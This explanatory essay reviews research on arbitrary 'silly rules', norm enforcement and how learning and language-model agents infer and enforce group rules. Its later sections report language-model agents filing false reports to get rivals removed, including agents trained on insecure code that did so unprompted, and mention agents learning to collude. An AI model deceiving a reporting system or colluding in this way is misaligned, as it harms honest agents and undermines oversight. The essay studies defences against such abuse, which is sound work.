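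Some participants then watched up to six others do the task. About 77 per cent followed the rule when they saw nobody else. Compliance fell by around eight percentage points when one member of a group of at least two broke the rule, and to 55 per cent when all six did. Watching everyone obey made little difference. Rule-breaking therefore spreads, but only partly. The results also suggest that a single bad example can influence people more than a good one, whereas agents in the model give each observation equal weight.

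The outsiders in the model are much more sensitive to punishment than these participants were. In a version where breaking the rule cancelled a donation to charity, 61 per cent complied with no threat of punishment, 62 per cent with a 10 per cent chance of losing all their money, and 78 per cent with a 90 per cent chance. Over the same range, an outsider in the model would go from never complying to always complying. Many real people would keep obeying without the threat of punishment, so a real group might survive a loss of punishers that would ruin the simulated one.

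### Punishers who never change

If households stop punishing because they think the others have stopped, a false rumour can come true. The simulated false alarm cannot show this, because types are fixed and the remaining punishers stay as willing to punish as ever. Silly rules might even speed up a real panic, since everyone would quickly see that their neighbours had stopped enforcing them.

Departures can also change the mix of types. Signalling lowers the payoffs of punishers but not of non-punishers, so punishers have more reason to leave. If 20 of the 60 punishers leave a group of 100 and every non-punisher stays, the share of punishers falls to 50 per cent and membership no longer benefits anyone. Members in the model ignore this because they estimate the share as if it were constant.

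The information in silly rules also depends on each punisher enforcing every rule. If some households punish unpainted doors but would never confront a man fishing with a net, a village that sees many painted doors will be too confident that its fishing rule will be enforced. Axelrod's metanorms game has a similar weakness.

Experiments can test whether people make this inference. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people who watch others punish some violations infer a general rule about enforcement and apply it to violations they have not seen before. Even if they do, they may be wrong about their neighbours. None of these experiments with people directly tests the 2018 model. A direct test would give some groups silly rules and others none, hide the number of punishers, let members leave, and then give them reason to doubt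 enforcement.

### Signals that people can fake

Silly rules help in the simulations only when signals take little effort to send, but such signals are also easy to fake. The 2018 model avoids this problem by assuming that all signals are honest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues support this assumption by citing the work of Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, but the model in that work also depends on honest signals.

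Some evidence suggests that people who follow a pointless rule when they have no reason to pretend also sustain more cooperation when grouped together. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2012), in *Rules, Rule-Following, and Cooperation*, had students walk a stick figure past five red lights. Waiting for green each time cost them about 2 euros. Without telling the students, the researchers split every eight into the four who had waited longest and the other four, and had each group play ten rounds of a public goods game. Both kinds of group began by contributing a little under 60 per cent of their money. By the last round, the rule-followers were contributing 64 per cent and the rule-breakers 29 per cent. Unsorted groups contributed 42 per cent.

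The students didn't know about the sorting, so nobody waited at the lights to get into a better group. If they had known, waiting might have been worthwhile. A free rider whose three partners each contributed 64 per cent of their 50 cents would earn about 26 cents more per round than one whose partners contributed 29 per cent. Eight such rounds would cover the 2 euros lost by waiting, provided the others kept contributing. The same silly rule may therefore not be able to both screen out free riders and give information about enforcement, because screening requires it to cost free riders more than they can gain by getting in, and giving information requires it to be cheap.

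### Markers of membership and burdens on minorities

Silly rules have several other possible explanations, including screening. They may also mark who belongs to a group, or people may copy them along with useful customs because they can't tell which ones are useful. Köster and colleagues mention Latin American communities that cook maize with ash. People there generally explain this as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which protects them from pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. An outsider might easily mistake the custom for a silly rule.

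Köster and colleagues reply that if silly rules were only markers or leftovers, a group would do better with few of them, but real societies have many. This argument is weak because groups often keep wasteful rules, as the blue-door example showed. The explanations are also compatible, so evidence that silly rules give information about enforcement would not show that the rules arose for that reason.

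Silly rules can also burden some people much more than others. Wylie and Gantman (2024), in *Cooperation, domination*, argue that punishment for breaking written rules helps people cooperate but also helps them control and oppress marginalised groups. They describe "phantom rules", written rules that people often break and consider morally trivial. In research they review, people who saw someone break both a social norm and a written rule often chose to punish the violation of the written rule, which gave them an easy justification.

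The 2018 model cannot represent this kind of harm. Only outsiders have to comply with the rules, and every punisher gives up the same small amount to signal, so no member can find a dress code humiliating or expensive. Selective enforcement would also make punishment less informative. If the village punishes unpainted doors only when newcomers own them, an observer learns that people will punish newcomers, but not whether they would punish a popular neighbour who set nets.

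### Machines that ignore silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would happen if many artificial agents joined a human group and took no part in enforcing its silly rules. They leave the question open, but their model suggests why it could matter. Suppose half of people's partners are machines that always enforce important rules and never enforce silly ones, and 60 per cent of the human partners enforce both. At a density of 0.9, people see willingness to punish in 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35 per cent of their meetings. With only important rules, the figure is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 80 per cent.

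A member who counts all meetings together will conclude that enforcement has failed and leave a group where enforcement works better than before. He could avoid this mistake by counting important and silly rules separately, but he would then lose most of the extra information that silly rules gave him. He could also keep a separate count for machines, if he can tell which partners are machines.

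## Getting a learning agent to acquire a group's rules

A machine can help enforce a group's silly rules only if it can find out what they are, and people rarely write them down. It needs what Gillian Hadfield and her colleagues call normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the acts that caused them and adjust its own conduct. The learning agents described so far had a lot of help. A judge program reported each violation to Alcaraz's taxi, and the berry-eating agents saw violators change colour. A stranger who arrives at the lake can learn only from what the villagers do and how they react to one another.

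### What a stranger can infer

Suppose the stranger arrives in the spawning month and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the village forbids nets. She assumes that households keep their nets ashore 95 per cent of the time if there is a ban and 50 per cent of the time if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, each household that she sees keeping its nets ashore multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after five such households they are

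(1/9) × 1.9⁵ = 2.75,

which is a probability of 0.73.

Now suppose she instead sees one household set a net and its neighbours punish it. If there is a ban, 5 per cent of households net anyway and the neighbours punish, say, four out of five of them, so she would see this 4 per cent of the time. If there is no ban, half the households net and perhaps one in 500 of those gets into a quarrel that looks like punishment, so she would see it 0.1 per cent of the time. The event is forty times more likely under a ban, so seeing it once raises her probability of a ban from 0.1 to 0.82.

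| What she sees | Odds of a ban multiplied by | Probability, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One household keeps its nets ashore | 1.9 | 0.17 |
| Five households keep their nets ashore | 24.8 | 0.73 |
| One household nets and its neighbours punish it | 40 | 0.82 |
| Five keep their nets ashore, then one nets and is punished | 990 | 0.99 |
| One household nets and nobody reacts | 0.02 | 0.002 |

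A sanction therefore gives her almost as much evidence as six abstentions. Unpunished netting is strong evidence against the rule. If she saw it after the five abstentions, the probability would drop from 0.73 to 0.05.

Abstentions are weak evidence partly because people may abstain for other reasons. If the fish are on the far side of the lake, households might leave their nets ashore 90 per cent of the time even without a ban. Five abstentions should then raise the probability of a ban only to 0.13, but a stranger who didn't know where the fish were would still arrive at 0.73.

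She could also mistake a habit for a rule. If all five households also wear red hats, she has as much reason to think the village requires them as to think it forbids nets. To tell the difference, she needs to see someone fish without a hat and be left alone, or try it herself.

### Learning to predict what the group punishes

Present research with language models builds on two earlier methods, one of which learns from sanctions and the other from conduct. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, trained small neural networks that learned from sanctions as follows:

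1. Whenever one agent is close enough to hit another with a punishing beam, a public record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval.
2. Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that a member of the group would fire.
3. An agent earns a small bonus for firing when its classifier puts that probability at 50 per cent or more. It loses twice as much for firing when the probability is lower.
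4. Reinforcement learning then teaches the agent to punish as the group does and to avoid punishment itself.

Nobody gives these agents a list of violations. An act counts as a violation only because the group has tended to punish it.

In one of the two games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries of each colour grow faster when they cover more of the field, so the group does best to agree on one colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. Each agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, which makes free riders easy to spot.

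Averaged over 20 runs, groups with the classifier planted more than half the field in a single colour. They also earned more in total than groups without it, even after losses from punishment. Groups with the classifier also did better in the second game, where they had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. They fired about as often as other groups in the first game and more often in the second, so the gain came from better-aimed punishment.

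Some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't, the classifiers learn the pattern and reinforce it. Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise almost any rule also applies here.

Successful enforcement can also remove the examples an agent learns from. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps, because otherwise the group's earnings rose early and then fell. They could not establish why. One plausible explanation is that once agents give up a punished act, the record contains no new examples of it, so the classifiers can no longer recognise it and the act returns.

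Agents did best when they learned from a full public record of sanctions. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves did worse, but still better than agents with no classifier. People in a village would have a comparable record only if gossip spread news of nearly every sanction.

The bonus for punishing with the group removes the second-order free-rider problem by assumption. The classifier takes only one picture at a time as input, so it can learn "punish grey agents" but not a rule about the order in which someone does things. These groups made their own rules as they learned, so the experiment did not test whether a newcomer could learn the rules of an established group.

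### Working out rules from conduct

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, put a learning agent into an established group as a newcomer and used no sanctions. The agent infers the group's rules from what others refrain from doing. It starts with a list of 68 possible rules and assumes that everyone else knows and mostly follows the same set of rules while pursuing their own interests.

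A prohibition on the list names an action and a result the action must not have, such as moving onto a square that holds apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when more than 30 per cent of the river is dirty, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

The stranger at the lake assumed her figures of 95 and 50 per cent, whereas the learner calculates such figures by planning. For each possible rule, it works out how valuable each action would be to another agent if that rule were in force, and treats more valuable actions as more likely. It then compares these predictions with what that agent does and updates the probability of the rule. Considering every combination of 68 rules would be impossible in practice, so the learner updates each rule's probability as if that rule were the only one.

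In the experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents who followed five rules. A rule counted as accepted if the learner gave it a probability of 0.95 or more. After 300 steps, the learner had accepted 83 per cent of the real rules, but only 32 per cent of the rules it had accepted were real. It had found about four of the five rules and added roughly nine that nobody was following. When the experienced agents followed only one rule, just 6 per cent of the accepted rules were real.

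The learner inferred some of the extra rules from situations that never arose. The cleaners never let the river get very dirty, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55 per cent dirty, and the learner concluded that moving then was forbidden. Other extra rules overlapped with real ones. The learner considered each rule separately, whereas an agent that considered them together could notice that one of them already explained the behaviour.

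The learner also missed a real rule because the others had trouble following it. Farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples, which meant chasing the cleaners across the map, and they often failed. After 300 steps, the learner gave this obligation a probability of only about 0.4. A sanction for late payment would have helped by showing that the others regarded it as a violation.

Oldenburg and Tan also replaced agents over time with newcomers who knew none of the rules. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations tended to die out even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because each obligation applied to a single role and a newcomer had few agents to learn it from. In another test, three agents that began with no rules came to agree on some rules, many of them silly.

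| | Classifier of sanctions | Rule induction |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Who punished whom, and what the punisher saw | What other agents do |
| Starts with | A public record and a bonus for punishing with the group | 68 possible rules, a model of the world and a wish to comply |
| Training | 50 million steps before the classifier stops learning | 300 steps |
| Produces | A prediction for each scene | A probability for each rule |
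| Typical mistake | May lose rules that nobody breaks | Accepts rules that nobody follows |

Rule induction is faster, but the comparison exaggerates its advantage, because choosing from 68 rules with a working model of the world is much easier than learning everything from pixels. A person who joins a real group isn't given a list of possible rules to choose from.

### NormGym

Language models can propose rules of their own, which removes the need for a list. They also know a great many human customs already, so a model that behaves well may be remembering a rule and not inferring it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, therefore made up 50 arbitrary rules and hid them from the models. The rules fall into four families:

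- Access: everyone must leave by the left door.
- Procedure: nobody may move on odd-numbered turns.
- Coordination: the queue at the counter must form a zigzag.
- Allocation: people in orange shirts leave by the left door, people in green by the bottom door and people in blue by the right.

The model controls a newcomer in a café, drawn as a grid, with five to nine other agents run by simple programs. All but one of these agents follow the rule, and one breaks it so that the newcomer can see violations. Any agent that breaks the rule gets a red X for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each of two goals, such as reaching a seat and then leaving, and loses 20 for each violation.

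The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step it chooses a move and writes down what it thinks the rule is. It then faces three new situations in the café and three in another building, such as a bank or a library, with its final answer fixed. In all six, the shortest route breaks the rule. An attempt counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without any violations.

| | Joint success in the café | Joint success elsewhere | Goals reached in the café |
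|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% | 3.0–49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| A planner that ignores the rule | 0% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed mostly because it did not know the rule. Telling it the rule raised its joint success rate by 46.7 percentage points, leaving a failure rate of only 9.3%. Results in other settings were close to those in the café, so what the leading models had learned was not specific to one floor plan.

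The ranking of the top two models is less certain, because they differ by 17 attempts out of 150 and the three café attempts for each rule all depend on the same 200 steps of learning. Claude Opus 5 did better with queueing rules, succeeding in 66.7 per cent of attempts compared with 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol did better with allocation rules, by 48.5 per cent to 30.3. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, so these scores may understate what the best current models can do.

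The human score of 88 per cent needs even more care, because Li and colleagues reported only the best result for each rule. Fifty people each tried two rules from a random selection of 25, an average of four people per rule. If each person had a 41 per cent chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.59⁴ = 0.88). The score establishes that people can solve the tasks, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but it does not show that people are better at them than the leading models.

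### Learning from one's own mistakes

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and little after that, although the models kept breaking the rule and being marked for it. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all after watching agents comply.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep a certain distance from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this imaginary rule, and none got a red X. NormGym marks every real violation with a red X, so one unmarked breach should have been enough to reject the rule. The model dropped it only when it received a mark itself.

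Memory limits do not explain this case, because the model could see the last ten steps, which would have included about 30 of those moves. But the gap between its own and others' violations may be partly due to the set-up. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt described the newcomer's own sanctions in words, whereas other agents' sanctions appeared as marks in the picture. The measurements also depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's grades of the guesses. Human raters agreed with those grades about 70 per cent of the time and disagreed about 14 per cent.

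Like the rule-induction learner, the models also tended to accept too many rules. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43 per cent had no basis in the real rule, and another 29 per cent repeated the instructions. In one run it described the queue correctly but invented an exit route and several areas to keep out of. Invented rules do not lower joint success as long as the newcomer still reaches its goals, so a model can score well even when some of the rules it guesses don't exist.

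Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other agents' moves were violations worked best, raising joint success from zero to 13.7 per cent (seven of 51 attempts). Its score on the training exercises improved much more, from 39.7 to 70.2 per cent on unfamiliar rules. It got better at judging single moves but still barely revised its guesses after watching others. Larger models might respond differently to the same training.

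### A debate with a hidden entry rule

In NormGym, a sanction is a visible mark on a particular move. People often punish less clearly, by going quiet or leaving someone out. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could learn from that kind of sanction. Three agents discuss difficult exam questions, and two of them know a hidden rule about how to write. Some of the 48 rules require a symbol or a certain number of paragraphs, and others use invented words, such as "plok" in place of "therefore".

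If the newcomer's last message followed the rule, the other two share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer correctly. If it didn't, they reply only "No response." Each question allows three rounds of discussion. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the 50 questions go on.

Giving the newcomer a memory of past discussions was not enough. It rarely followed the rules, even when a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, did the work. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component, which they call a normative module, to rewrite each message before the newcomer sent it. They tried four designs:

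| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match past conversations, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the rule behind the other agents' conversations, then edits the message to fit |
| Contrastive | Compares the other agents' messages with the newcomer's rejected ones, and revises its guess over time |
| Theory of Mind | Keeps notes on its own guess and on what each other agent seems to believe, then combines them |

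Direct Edit did best, with an average of 61 per cent of messages following the rule, although it includes no step for inferring the rule. The model inside the module mattered at least as much as the design. Averages were 69 per cent with Gemma 4 31B, 36 per cent with Qwen3 8B and 35 per cent with GPT-5 Nano.

Some rules were hard to follow even if a module recognised them. Modules did well when a rule required one symbol and badly when it required a word exactly twice. Other differences had little to do with difficulty. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time. Contrastive's editing prompt told the model to use no special characters, although about a third of the rules require one, which may explain some of Contrastive's zero scores.

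The researchers then gave the other agents habits that nobody enforced. In one case the rule required a lightning symbol, and the habits were a star symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The module's inferred rule required all four in every message. In general, the modules that followed the real rule most often also copied the most habits. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which give more weight to sanctions, still copied habits, but somewhat less.

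Young children also copy pointless actions (over-imitation), but Stefanie Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that preschoolers did so less when copying had a downside. To test whether language models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or listing at least twelve steps of reasoning. Both the newcomer and its module were given this limit.

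If the module had ignored the habits, the newcomer could easily have stayed within the limit. Instead, its accuracy and rule-following fell in almost every version of the test, and both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying the habits even when this hurt their performance. Another possible cause is that sonnets and long lists made the real rule harder to find in the transcripts. Counting the sonnets the newcomer attempted would help distinguish the two explanations.

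### Why the tests disagree about imitation

Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they gave all the other agents a meaningless habit, such as pausing after every move. They tested eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored perfectly, and it kept its perfect score on six. On one of the other two, it inferred a rule about queueing and giving way from the pauses and missed the real rule about doors.

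GPT-5.6 Sol was among the strongest models available in mid-2026, while the newcomer in the debates was the small Gemma 3 4B, with modules that ran on small or medium-sized models. The choice of rules also favoured GPT-5.6 Sol, since it had already solved all eight. A fairer comparison would use the same models in both tests.

Sanctions were easier to interpret in NormGym, too, because a red X appears as soon as an agent makes a forbidden move, and there are only five possible actions. The sanction "No response." applies to a whole message. If the newcomer's message has no lightning symbol, no star, no "side" and no "velmish", any of the four omissions could be the reason for the silence. If it then adds all four and the others start answering, it still doesn't know which of them mattered.

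If the newcomer knew that exactly one of the habits was required, it could identify it in two messages by leaving out half of the remaining candidates each time. The first message would have an even chance of getting no answer. When the extra habits have no drawback, copying them all is a sensible way to avoid that risk. The 200-word cap matters because it gives the newcomer a reason to experiment.

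The debate task also encourages copying. The Direct Edit prompt is to make the message consistent with the patterns in past conversations and doesn't mention sanctions, so a model that reproduces a star is following the prompt. This objection doesn't apply to Contrastive, whose prompt is to find the simplest rule that explains who gets excluded.

Finally, the two teams measured different things. One team counted copied habits directly in its debates. In NormGym, a newcomer that paused along with everyone else would take longer but could still get a perfect score. The six perfect scores therefore show that the habit did no harm in those cases, but not how much of it the model copied.

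### Knowing, inferring, obeying and enforcing

A test of normative competence can go wrong by confusing four abilities: knowing a rule from training, inferring a rule from observation, obeying a rule once it is known, and enforcing it on others.

Knowledge of rules is the easiest to test but the least useful for predicting how an agent would cope in an unfamiliar group. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, asked five older models about short stories in which people followed or broke familiar rules, such as knocking before entering a room. GPT-4o answered more than 96 per cent of questions about the written stories correctly. A model could score this well and still fail completely in a village that forbids knocking. Tests with games can have the same problem. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that when a model is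 told it is playing a public goods game, that game was probably in its training data.

Making the rules arbitrary mostly prevents an agent from recalling them, but a compliance score still doesn't separate inferring the rules from obeying them. An agent can comply without inferring anything. When Li and colleagues trained simple reinforcement learning agents with a penalty for violations, many learned to stand still. They waited on more than half of their steps and seldom reached their goals. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the agents reached almost every goal in the café but broke the rules constantly. Requiring both success and compliance catches this kind of evasion, but not imitation.

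An agent can infer a rule correctly and still fail to follow it. For example, it may infer that it must use a word exactly twice, then use it three times. Telling the agent the rule in a separate trial measures how often it can follow the rule once it has it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about half as often when it had to infer the rule as when it was told, which suggests that it had understood the rule well enough to act on it in about half of its attempts.

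| Ability | Test for a newcomer to the lake | Mistake the test should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Ask about a familiar rule | Confusing a rule with a preference |
| Inferring | Hide an arbitrary rule, add a harmless habit, and ask what the rule is | Listing the habit as a rule |
| Obeying | State the rule and give the newcomer a reason to break it | Complying only by doing nothing |
| Enforcing | Let it punish others at a small loss to itself | Ignoring violators, or punishing people who broke no rule |

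Neither NormGym nor the debates let the newcomer punish anyone. The closest they come is the NormGym training exercise in which a model judges other agents' moves. The small model got 53.4 per cent right before training, compared with 50 for guessing, and 79.9 per cent after training on that exercise alone. Unlike a real punisher, though, the model gives up nothing when it judges a violation. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) lets agents report one another, but it states the rules in their prompts, so they have nothing to infer.

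Both new tests also make learning easier than a real group would, because the rules never change and every violation by the newcomer brings an immediate sanction. On the lake, where nets go out at night, neighbours might punish only one violation in five. Seeing someone punished for using a net would then multiply the stranger's odds that a ban exists by 10 instead of 40, and seeing a net go unpunished would cut those odds to about a twelfth instead of a fiftieth. An agent that has learned to treat one unpunished act as proof that there is no rule would do well in NormGym but badly in the village.

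Mistaking a habit for a rule would also matter more if the newcomer could punish. An agent that wrongly believes the village requires red hats does little harm by wearing one. If it starts punishing bareheaded fishers, it harms people who have done nothing wrong and gives any stranger who sees it good reason to think hats are compulsory.

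## Enforcing rules among AI agents

In some other experiments, language-model agents can fine, reward or report one another, unlike the newcomers in NormGym and the debates. Much of the theory still applies, because an agent still gives something up to punish another and an accuser can still lie. But these agents' behavior depends on their training and instructions, so a designer can't assume that they will punish as people do, or that they will punish only when they benefit from it.

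### Paying to punish

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of language-model agents fish in a shared lake. Smaller models generally overfished it until no fish were left. The agents could discuss their catches, but they could not give up some of their own gains to punish one another.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents that option in a public goods game. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds, each with three steps:

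1. Each agent joins either a group whose members can sanction one another or a group whose members cannot.
2. It receives 20 tokens and contributes any number of them to its group's project, which multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally.
3. Members of the sanctioning group can spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. A token of punishment takes 3 tokens from its target, and a token of reward adds 1.

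If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, an agent gains 20 × (1 − 1.6/7) = 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20. The other six can deter it by threatening to spend one token each to punish it, which would cost it 18 tokens. If only five of them punish, the penalty falls to 15 tokens and free riding is profitable again.

The human figures below come from a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach.

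| | Average contribution | Share choosing the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% by the end | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

People punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Rewards move tokens from one agent to another, whereas each token spent on punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. This helps explain why GPT-4o contributed less than Llama but earned more. With high reasoning, o3-mini earned less than the 40 tokens a round that seven free riders would have earned.

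These totals don't show one disadvantage of rewards. Agents have to pay rewards in every round, whereas a threat of punishment costs nothing while everyone complies. Each agent can save tokens by leaving the rewards to others, so a group that relies on rewards faces the second-order free-rider problem even when nobody breaks a rule.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less than others. The reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6 tokens on average, and the others between 13.7 and 18.7. But the two groups also differ in other ways, and o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, though the last figure comes from a single run. Testing ended in March 2025, so every model compared is now several generations old. The experiment is better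 evidence that models differ widely than that reasoning makes them cooperate less.

### Reporting a competitor

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt study a harsher sanction. Agents can report one another, and a report can permanently remove its target from the simulation. Ye and Steinhardt built three environments, each with rules adapted from a real policy.

| Environment | What agents compete for | Source of the rules |
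|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Votes from 64 simulated users for their social media posts | Meta's advertising standards |
| Chatbots | Simulated users' preference between two answers | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishing | A catch from a shared stock that grows back | The United Nations' code for responsible fisheries |

In every 15-round run, half the agents were compliant and half were not. There were four kinds of non-compliant agent. One was a model trained further on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. The other three were instructed to compete ruthlessly, with no, some or explicit encouragement to misuse the reporting system. Pairing each kind with each environment gave 12 settings.

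At first, any report immediately removed the agent it targeted. Non-compliant agents broke more rules than the others and also filed false reports to remove competitors. Those trained on bad advice and insecure code did this in the marketing and chatbot environments without being trained or told to. Compliant agents there were removed nearly as fast as the rest. The same happened with a second base model, and false reports were about as common with 16 competitors as with 64.

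Hadfield and Weingast's model leaves out this kind of false complaint. When a designer adds reporting to a competitive market, its members can use false complaints to compete with each other.

In the fishing environment, the agents trained on bad data mostly reported real violations, although they committed violations themselves. This resembles the hypocrisy that Heckathorn thought might help collective action get started. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to the agents' interests. A marketer benefits from removing any rival, while a fisher benefits most from removing one who takes too much. This explanation is incomplete, since removing any fisher leaves more for the others. The environment also did not guarantee honesty, since agents instructed to win at all costs filed many false reports there too.

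### Five ways to treat a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared the original mechanism with four alternatives.

| Mechanism | What happens after a report |
|---|---|
| Naive | The target is out at once |
| Checked | A small language model examines the case and removes the target if the violation is clear |
| Backfire | As in Checked, but a reporter whose accusation fails is out instead |
| RepVote | Reports count in proportion to the reporter's reputation, and the model examines a case only when enough weight has built up |
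| EscRepVote | As in RepVote, but each further false report does more damage to the reporter's reputation |

RepVote calculates reputation from the number of valid reports, v, and false reports, f, that an agent has filed:

reputation = (2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A new agent starts at 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. EscRepVote uses a penalty factor of 3 and multiplies it by 1 for the first false report, 2 for the second, and so on:

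reputation = (2 + v)/(3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a running total against the target. When the total reaches 2/3, the checking model examines the case, the reporters' reputations change based on the result, and the total resets to zero. A new agent's reputation is high enough for a single report to start a check. The table covers agents that have filed only false reports.

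| False reports | Reputation, simple counting | Reports needed for a check | Reputation, escalating penalties | Reports needed for a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.10 | 7 |

An agent can repair its reputation by filing valid reports. Under simple counting, two valid reports make up for each false one, so a third of an agent's reports can be false indefinitely without its reputation falling below where it started. Under escalating penalties, the agent needs six valid reports to make up for the first false one, 12 more for the second and 18 more for the third. An agent that keeps its reputation at 2/3 or above can file 100 false reports out of 300 under simple counting, but only nine under escalating penalties.

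The same arithmetic eventually lowers the reputation of honest agents that make mistakes. Suppose 5 per cent of a careful agent's reports are wrong. Under escalating penalties, its reputation is 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.54 after 200, at which point its report alone is no longer enough to start a check. Simple counting would give it a reputation of 0.95. Runs of 15 rounds are too short to reveal this problem. A permanent platform would probably have to stop counting old mistakes.

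### No mechanism is best everywhere

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by tracking the shares of violators and of compliant agents it removed throughout each run. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | Settings in which it scored best | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 2 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 5 | 0.72 |
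| RepVote | 1 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 4 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and missed second place in the other by 0.01. It also needed less checking than Checked in eight settings. Backfire came first more often, but only where the instructions encouraged agents to misuse reports. Its lowest score came in the chatbot environment with agents trained on bad data. Backfire removes agents that lie habitually, but it just as readily removes a compliant agent for one honest mistake or for an error by the checking model.

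A designer who expects blatant abuse might therefore choose Backfire, while EscRepVote is safer for one who doesn't know what to expect. The exact rankings are less reliable. In one marketing setting, EscRepVote averaged 2.76 over eight runs, but 3.40 over four runs in a separate test. Some gaps between mechanisms are much smaller than this difference.

The results also depend heavily on language models as judges. GPT-5 mini decided which agents had really broken a rule, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B examined reports during the runs. When a more expensive model reviewed GPT-5 mini's decisions, the two agreed on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, and GPT-5 mini had missed violations more often than it had reported false ones. This comparison would not reveal any errors that both models made. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to deceive the checking model.

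The labelling of agents may also have affected the scores. An agent counts as a violator if it breaks a rule at any point in the run, so one that leaves in the second round has had little time to break one. This could worsen the scores of mechanisms that remove agents quickly. Filing a report doesn't directly reduce an agent's payoff, so the simulations don't test whether agents would give up part of their own payoff to enforce a rule.

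### A public schedule of sanctions

In another approach, a program rather than the agents' competitors enforces the rules. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that developers can't rely on training alone to keep groups of agents within the rules, because agents that behave well separately may still learn to collude. They propose changing the agents' incentives with a governance graph, which specifies who may do what, what others can observe and which acts bring sanctions.

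Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a simple governance graph in a companion paper. The graph is a public file that lists four main conditions for a firm (active, warned, fined and suspended) and the permitted moves between them, including ways back to good standing. Two programs, neither of them a language model, enforce the rules. One looks for signs of collusion in market data, and the other applies only the sanctions listed in the file and records each one in a log that nobody can alter.

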